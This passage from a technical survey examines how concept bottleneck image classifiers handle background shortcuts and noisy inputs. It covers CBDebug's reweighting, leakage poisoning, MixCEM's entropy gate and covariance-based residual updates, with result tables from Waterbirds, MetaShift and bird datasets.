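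The figures still allow a rough check on the residual network. The experts covered 91% of all images and apparently 87% of waterbirds on land, so the residual handled a larger share of the group that the shortcut had harmed. For the experts plus residual to reach 92.1% accuracy in that group, the residual must have been right on about (92.1 − 0.87 × 93.7) / 0.13 = 81% of its share. The same calculation for all images gives about 82%. These estimates suggest that backgrounds did not mislead the repaired residual much more in this group than elsewhere. The estimates come only from accuracy, so they don't show which features the residual used.

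### From marked concepts to new training weights

Metadata normalisation needs a background value for every image, which few datasets include. CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra present in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, needs much less input. A person reads the list of concepts that a model uses and marks those that should not matter. CBDebug then deletes those concepts and retrains the model in a way that makes the shortcut less useful.

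The retraining has three stages:

1. **Label.** CBDebug uses the model's own concept scores to estimate how strongly each marked concept is present in each training image. If the person marked "beach" and "forest", every image now has a score for both.
2. **Reweight.** It makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are in random order, so that the marked concepts no longer predict them. A classifier learns to tell the shuffled pairs of scores and labels from the original ones. With η for the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is η / (1 − η). A waterbird in a forest is rare in the original data but common in the shuffled copy. If η is 0.8, its weight is 4.
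3. **Augment.** It alters images with low weights, which are the ones where the shortcut agrees with the label. For a model with text concepts, it blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a picture of a marked concept, such as bamboo over a duck on a lake. The label stays the same.

The weights for one user's choices show the extent of this on Waterbirds. The last column, calculated from the group sizes, gives the weights that would make bird type and background fully independent.

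| Group | Training images | Average weight from CBDebug | Weight for full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Only 5% of the waterbirds in the training data are on land. CBDebug's weights raise this share to about 39%, but making background independent of bird type would require 74%. CBDebug therefore weakens the shortcut without removing it, probably because the concept scores only roughly indicate the true background.

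The method also needs some images where the shortcut fails. If every waterbird were on water, reweighting would have no counterexamples to emphasise, and only the blended images could break the link between bird and background. TravelingBirds has this problem, since each species appears in a single type of place.

### Six users and two kinds of model

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark concepts in two kinds of model, neither of which has a residual channel. One was a post-hoc CBM built on CLIP. The other was PIP-Net, a prototype model that learns its own concepts and shows each one as a set of image patches. The students worked on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

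The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three trained models in the first row and over six user sessions in the others.

| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Deletion alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
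| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, deletion alone roughly halved worst-group accuracy, while CBDebug doubled it. Nearly all of CBDebug's gain came from reweighting. Reweighting alone scored 3.7 points higher than the full method, a small difference given standard deviations of about 16. Augmentation alone had no effect on this model, although it helped PIP-Net more than reweighting did on the same data.

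Some of the variation may come from the users. Pairs of users who saw the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51.4% of the Waterbirds concepts, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net. People can easily recognise a patch of bamboo as background but may disagree about a phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body". Enouen and Galhotra also found that results for the post-hoc CBM depended heavily on the random starting point of training.

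Even after CBDebug, the post-hoc CBM misclassified about half the birds in its worst group. The network that Ghosh and colleagues repaired performed much better before the repair, and its image features changed during fine-tuning. CBDebug retrained only the post-hoc CBM's linear label predictor and left the CLIP features unchanged. When CBDebug retrained all of PIP-Net, worst-group accuracy reached 79.4%. Two methods that use no human feedback scored 71.7% and 75.4% on PIP-Net. One of them was JTT, which hardly improved on the original model when Enouen and Galhotra chose its settings without group labels.

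### Why deletion can backfire

A label predictor fits its weights together, so deleting one of them upsets the balance among the rest. Imagine a model that scores an image as

3 × lake + 1 × duck-like body − 2

and predicts "waterbird" when the total is positive. A duck on a lake scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If a user deletes "lake", the same duck scores −1 and becomes a landbird, as does every other duck. The remaining concept still separates the two kinds of bird perfectly, but the cut-off is now in the wrong place. Retraining could correct it by changing the −2 to −0.5.

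In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) limited each class to about ten concepts and replaced the usual linear label predictor with one derived from decision trees. When they deleted the background concepts, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 97.7% for landbirds on water, but fell from 89.3% to 36.1% for waterbirds on water and from 34.9% to 11.7% for waterbirds on land. The model had started classifying most birds as landbirds. Retraining on bird concepts alone raised accuracy for waterbirds on land to 41.3%.

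When Bénard and colleagues deleted the shortcut from a model with a linear predictor, it classified every bird on its usual background correctly and every other bird incorrectly. If the reported figures are right, the model was sorting images perfectly by background. They interpret the result as a model with no useful signal left, but such a model would give every image the same label, and so would classify one kind of bird correctly on both backgrounds. Either the remaining bird concepts carried the background information or the figures contain an error.

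Bénard and colleagues also deleted "cat" from a linear model trained to recognise beds from photographs with cats. Accuracy on beds photographed with dogs fell from 0.78 to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported gains from similar deletions on MetaShift, so the effect of deletion varies widely even between closely related experiments.

Deletion seems safer when a model has many other features to use. PIP-Net used between 100 and 200 concepts and improved slightly after deletion, while the post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM had relied on the dominant shortcut instead of relevant concepts.

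Studies that edit CLIP's embedding directly, without a concept bottleneck, have found similar results. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. The classifier compared images with class names and had no weights fitted to biased data, so removing concepts could not upset any such balance. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) edits a linear classifier that did learn from the embedding. It reports that the classifier recognised 48% of waterbirds on land before editing and 60% after an earlier method removed hand-picked concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest". A new method that chooses the concepts automatically raised accuracy in this group by 23%.

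### New backgrounds for old

Ordinary retraining rebalances the weights, but it uses the same biased data, in which the background still predicts the label. A large concept bank contains many concepts that can describe a background. Users see only the concepts that the model currently relies on, so they cannot mark the ones it will rely on after retraining.

Enouen and Galhotra found such substitutions by listing the five most important concepts for each class before and after retraining.

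| Class | Shortcut in the original model | New concept after ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | "harbor", "lake" | "water" |
| Landbird | "forest", "tree" | "bamboo" |
| Cat | "bookcase" | "bedroom" |
| Dark hair | "male face" | "ceiling", "pillar" |

After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both kinds of bird were all bird features, such as "duck-like body" and "olive crown". The weights cause this by weakening the correlation between the bird labels and land or water. This makes "bamboo" much less useful for prediction, along with "forest", even if nobody marked "bamboo".

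The results were less clear for dark hair. After CBDebug, its top concepts were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house", only some of which obviously relate to hair. The concept names may also be misleading, for the reasons given in the previous section. A concept called "olive upper tail" could respond partly to foliage, and Enouen and Galhotra did not edit images to check.

### Faces and skin lesions

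Enouen and Galhotra asked GPT-3.5 to mark the concepts so they could test more data without more volunteers. On Waterbirds, its choices gave results similar to the users'. Worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc CBM was 2.5% after deletion alone, 38.0% after ordinary retraining and 58.3% with CBDebug.

On CelebA, the task was to tell blonde from dark hair, with the person's gender as the shortcut. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, and reweighting without augmentation raised it to 53.3%. CBDebug also lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%, so the model became less accurate on at least some of the other groups.

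The ISIC test used images of skin lesions, with shortcuts such as rulers, ink marks and plasters. The original model's AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ordinary retraining left it at 0.38, and augmentation alone lowered it to 0.19. CBDebug raised it to 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over three models. This is a clear improvement, but a score so close to chance would be of little use to a dermatologist.

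### If the model had a residual channel

Enouen and Galhotra did not test CBDebug on a model with a residual channel. In PCBM-h, naming a shortcut would not change the model's parameters. Deleting its concept would change only the label predictor g, not the residual predictor r. Retraining against the shortcut could change both, but only if it also refits r with the new weights.

Refitting r on the original, unweighted data could make the problem worse. With the background concepts gone, g explains less of the biased labels and leaves more for r to fit, which r could do effectively by using the background. The shortcut would then have moved from g to r, where users can no longer identify it by name.

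Using the same weights for r should make it rely less on the background, but this may not be enough. CBDebug gives the 56 waterbirds on land a large influence on training. A linear residual on a CLIP embedding has 768 numbers for each image, so it could fit those few birds through accidental details that do not recur in new photographs. The sparse bottleneck has far less capacity to do this. CBDebug also calculates its weights from concepts that a user has marked, so it could not calculate weights for a shortcut that appears only in the residual unless someone first named it.

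The closest existing experiment adds a residual to a post-hoc CBM after training. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) adapted such a model to unlabelled Waterbirds test images and raised accuracy on its worse class from 27.8% to 43.0%. An automatic naming method matched three of the five new residual vectors to feathers, wings and beaks, which the original concept bank had lacked. But adapting the label predictor alone worked about as well. In the adapted model, land concepts had also begun to count in favour of "waterbird", so part of the gain may have come from learning the background link in reverse. Separating these effects would require measuring accuracy for each combination of bird and background, with the residual switched on and off.

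## What does the residual do when test inputs change?

When test inputs change, a residual channel can fail either because it learned a shortcut that no longer predicts the label or because the inputs are unlike any in training. MixCEM (2025) greatly reduces the damage from unfamiliar inputs once a person corrects the concepts, and it did fairly well in the one test that changed a background shortcut. A design from October 2026 also updates the residual when a person corrects a concept, but it was not tested on changed inputs. Neither team identified the features in a residual, so all of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour.

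### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a residual has learned to predict severe arthritis from the traces a mobile scanner leaves in knee X-rays. The hospital then starts using the mobile scanner for every patient. The residual still detects the traces, and its output stays within the range it had in training. The output is misleading only because the traces are no longer associated with arthritis.

Suppose the scanner develops a fault that scatters black and white speckles over every image. A doctor can still read the X-ray, but the residual has never processed an image like it, so its output may lie far outside the training range. This can happen even if the residual learned only a real sign of disease. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) uses a noisy but readable X-ray as an example of an input on which an expert's corrections should help. Undamaged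 images can also be unfamiliar, such as the paper's example of a chicken in flight.

A safeguard can sometimes detect an unfamiliar input from the image alone, but a broken shortcut is harder to detect because the knee and the scanner traces each look normal and only the link between them has changed.

### Leakage poisoning

When a person corrects a model's concept values for an unfamiliar image, the residual information stays the same and can still spoil the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem "leakage poisoning."

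In an invented example, a model labels a bird "raven" rather than "crow" when

2 × large − 1 + r

is positive. The concept "large" is 1 or 0, and on ordinary photographs the residual r lies between −0.5 and 0.5. On a noisy photograph of a raven, the model wrongly sets "large" to 0 and r falls to −3, so the score is −4. A birdwatcher changes "large" to 1, but the score rises only to −2 and the label remains "crow". Without r, the same correction would give a score of 1 and the right label.

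In a concept embedding model, the vector that a correction selects still depends on the photograph, so noise can distort it too.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect by setting as many as 10% of the pixel colour values in bird photographs to their minimum or maximum. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 22 of the 112 bird concepts.

| Model | Ordinary images, no corrections | Ordinary images, all concepts corrected | Noisy images, no corrections | Noisy images, all concepts corrected |
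|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 56.5 | 79.6 | 5.4 | 79.6 |
| CBM with added unnamed units | 72.1 | 87.5 | 4.8 | 24.3 |
| PCBM-h | 70.7 | 77.2 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4 | 92.1 | 6.8 | 44.6 |

After all the corrections, the plain CBM scored the same on noisy and ordinary images. Each correction sets a concept to a constant, so after the last one the label predictor receives the same values whether or not the image is noisy. The three models with a residual were more accurate than the plain CBM on ordinary images before any corrections, but far less accurate on noisy images after all of them.

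Noise also ruined the concept predictions, so every model did badly before corrections. "Poisoning" therefore refers only to the accuracy that corrections do not restore.

With all 112 bird concepts, the concept embedding model recovered almost completely, to 96.1% on noisy images against 98.8% on ordinary ones. A complete list of concepts did not prevent poisoning on the animal photographs, where the same model, with all 85 concepts corrected, reached 98.9% on ordinary images but only 44.8% on noisy ones. PCBM-h and the CBM with unnamed units both recovered to about 99% on the same noisy images. The harm the residual does seems to depend on how heavily the label predictor relies on it, as well as on the concept list.

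Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the values that reach the label predictor in a concept embedding model. Noisy and ordinary bird images formed separate clusters, even after every concept had been corrected. Such maps can distort distances, but these are consistent with the loss of accuracy.

### How MixCEM limits the residual

A second observation suggested a remedy. Concept predictions were much less certain on noisy birds than on ordinary ones, so uncertainty might indicate when to turn the residual down. MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, uses this signal separately for each concept:

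1. It learns two fixed vectors for concept i, eᵢ⁺ for "present" and eᵢ⁻ for "absent". They are the same for every image.
2. It computes two residual vectors from the image, rᵢ⁺(x) and rᵢ⁻(x).
3. It estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, using the fixed and residual vectors together.
4. It scales the residual vectors by the certainty of that estimate and adds them to the fixed ones:

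vᵢ⁺ = eᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x)

and likewise for vᵢ⁻. H is the entropy of the concept prediction, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5.

5. It mixes the two vectors according to pᵢ, as a concept embedding model does, and passes the results for all the concepts to a linear label predictor.

At a probability of 0.99, the gate 1 − H lets through 92% of the residual. At 0.6 it lets through only 3%.

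When a person corrects a concept, the new value of pᵢ changes the mixture in step 5, but the gate has to keep using the model's original estimate. If the gate used the corrected value of 1, the entropy would be zero and the whole residual would pass through, no matter how noisy the image was.

Networks are often overconfident, which would leave the gate too far open. After training, MixCEM therefore calibrates each concept on validation images by fitting two numbers, α and β, in

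pᵢ = σ(αzᵢ + β)

where zᵢ is the raw concept score and σ converts it to a probability. For example, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 and opens the gate to 87%. If calibration sets α to 0.5 and β to 0, the probability falls to 0.88 and the gate to 47%.

Training also includes a "prior error", the label error when the model uses only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. This trains the fixed vectors to predict the label as well as possible without the residual. MixCEM also applies residual dropout, and at test time it averages 50 predictions, each with different residuals dropped.

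### Results on noisy and altered images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six tasks: birds and animals, each with a full and a reduced concept list, celebrity faces with six attributes as concepts, and CIFAR-10 with 143 text concepts. Without noise or corrections, MixCEM was never more than 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the concept embedding model.

The next table shows accuracy on noisy images before and after correcting every concept. IntCEM is a concept embedding model that also receives corrections during training.

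| Task | Plain CBM | Concept embedding model | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 14.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 96.1 | 11.0 → 99.7 | 17.3 → 99.9 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 5.4 → 79.6 | 6.8 → 44.6 | 8.0 → 78.0 | 11.6 → 90.4 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 16.0 → 99.5 | 20.2 → 44.8 | 16.1 → 64.7 | 17.8 → 100.0 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 15.4 → 69.6 | 17.4 → 35.5 | 20.0 → 42.1 | 16.7 → 83.7 |

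MixCEM's advantage appears mainly after corrections. Before any corrections, it was the most accurate of the four models on noisy birds but not on noisy animals, and its accuracy was below 20% on all four tasks. Reducing the influence of a distorted residual does not fix a wrong concept prediction, so someone who can recognise the concepts in the image still has to correct it.

For comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the label from the true concepts alone. It reached 87.6% accuracy with the 22 bird concepts and 76.4% with the nine animal concepts. MixCEM exceeded both figures on noisy images, so its residual apparently still supplied some useful information. But on CIFAR-10, MixCEM did worse than the concept-only network, perhaps because the concept labels came from an image-text model and contained errors.

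The advantage also held for other changes. When the images were shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding model and IntCEM after all corrections. In another test, the models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. The task was to judge whether 11 digits added up to more than a quarter of the largest possible sum, with only five of the digits available as concepts. After all corrections, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points above the concept embedding model's and 7 above IntCEM's.

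Calibration helped most on the two tasks with reduced concept lists, but MixCEM recovered high accuracy after corrections even without calibration. A low weight on the prior error reduced accuracy after corrections on both ordinary and noisy bird images. More of the benefit may therefore come from training the fixed vectors to work alone than from finely adjusting the gate.

### A changed background

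Noise, blur and shrinking make images unfamiliar but do not reverse a known shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did reverse one in an experiment that trained the models on TravelingBirds, where the background matches the species in training but changes in the test. For example, yellow-headed blackbirds appeared on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in the test.

With the reduced concept list, MixCEM was more accurate than the other designs on the changed backgrounds, before and after corrections. Once every concept was corrected, its accuracy was more than 10 points higher than IntCEM's. This is the best evidence so far that a design with a residual can limit the damage from a background shortcut.

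The result was less favourable to MixCEM with all 112 concepts. Before corrections, three other designs did better on the changed backgrounds: the plain CBM, the CBM with unnamed units, and a probabilistic CBM that represents concepts as distributions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant concept representations make it harder for a model to use the background. That could explain the results for the plain and probabilistic CBMs, but the other CBM's unnamed units could carry the background directly.

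The comparison does not separate the gate's effect from that of the rest of MixCEM. The prior error alone could reduce reliance on the background, for much the same reason that fitting the concepts before the residual can. Neither would remove a background that supplies information missing from the concepts.

### Why the gate may stay open

The gate depends on how uncertain the model is about a concept, not on how reliable the residual is. If a photograph shows a waterbird in a forest with its webbed feet clearly visible, the model may give "webbed feet" a probability of 0.99, and the gate will let through 92% of the residual for that concept. If that residual encodes the forest, it will push the prediction towards "landbird" almost as strongly as it did in training.

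Correcting the concept would not help, because the concept is already right. Calibration would probably not help either. It uses validation images, and if waterbirds appear on water in those images too, calibrating on them would not make the model less confident about a waterbird in a forest.

This argument rests on the formula, and no experiment has tested it directly. The gate could work better than the argument suggests if the model partly uses water to detect webbed feet, because a forest background would then make it less certain about them and begin to close the gate. Something like this may have happened in TravelingBirds, where Koh and colleagues found that changed backgrounds more than doubled the concept error of plain CBMs. In that case, the gate would work because the shortcut had also affected the concepts, so it would protect least when the concept detectors were good.

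Pasting the same bird onto several familiar backgrounds would show whether the residual lets the background affect the predicted species. It does if the prediction changes while the concept probabilities and the gate stay the same.

### Updating the residual after a correction

MixCEM leaves the content of the residual unchanged when a person corrects a concept, while Marcou and colleagues' Residual Stochastic CBM updates it.

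For each image, the network predicts an average score for every concept and residual variable, and a covariance matrix that estimates which scores are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the network has underestimated one concept, it has probably also underestimated the concepts and residual variables that vary with it.

Let μ_c and μ_r be the average concept and residual scores, and let Σ_cc, Σ_rr and Σ_rc be the covariances among the concepts, among the residual variables and between the two groups. When a person corrects all the concepts to the scores z, the residual's new average and covariance are

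μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

The first formula moves the residual in proportion to the size of the correction and the strength of the link. The second reduces the remaining uncertainty.

For example, a model might have one concept, "bone spur", and one residual variable that happens to track a narrowed joint. Their average scores are −1 and −0.5 respectively, each has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. A doctor sees a bone spur and corrects its score to 2, a change of 3. The residual's average becomes −0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.3, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. At the average score, the probability that the model switches the residual variable on rises from 38% to 79%. If the covariance were zero, the correction would leave the residual's average at −0.5.

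Marcou and colleagues tested the model on ordinary photographs of birds and animals. With 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose to more than 90% after all corrections, higher than that of a linear classifier given only the true concepts. The model also did better than a concept embedding model after the first few corrections, which matters because experts rarely have time to correct everything. On the animal photographs, the first corrections made concept predictions slightly worse overall, but they recovered with further corrections.

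For corrections to work when the residual is large, the model needs both the update and the training term that penalises wrong labels after correction. Marcou and colleagues took that term from Espinosa Zarlenga, who showed that it also makes simpler designs with large residuals respond to corrections. Like the sufficiency condition for benign leakage, the term does not distinguish a shortcut from an unknown concept.

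### When the covariance contains the shortcut

The formula is the same whatever the residual variable represents. Suppose the variable in the knee example tracks the mobile scanner instead of a narrowed joint. If patients with bone spurs were usually X-rayed on that scanner, the model could learn the same covariance of 0.6. The doctor's correction would then move the residual towards "mobile scanner", even for an image from the fixed machine.

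The update might improve the prediction for a patient with severe arthritis who was imaged on the fixed scanner, because it would push a misleading residual towards the value that usually goes with severe disease. But if a patient had a bone spur and only mild arthritis, the model would count the bone spur twice, once as a concept and again through the scanner variable, and might overstate the disease. In both cases the residual would no longer describe the image.

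The doctor's correction might barely change a conspicuous shortcut. If the scanner traces are so clear that the residual variable has a variance of only 0.01, its covariance with the bone spur can be at most 0.1. The correction would then shift the residual variable by at most 0.3, and the shortcut would remain in the prediction much as it does in PCBM-h. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that concepts and residual variables can rise and fall together across a dataset yet have little covariance within any one image.

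Training includes a penalty on links between variables. The penalty applies equally to all links, so it should remove weak, accidental ones more readily than a strong spurious correlation that holds across the whole dataset. Noise could also cause problems, because the network computes both the averages and the covariance from the image, and an unfamiliar image could distort either.

These arguments also come from the formulas, since Marcou and colleagues did not test changed backgrounds, noise or any other shift. A direct test would make the same corrections on biased and clean images, once with the learned covariance and once with the links between concepts and residual set to zero. If the learned links improved accuracy on biased images but reduced it on clean ones, the update would be spreading the shortcut.
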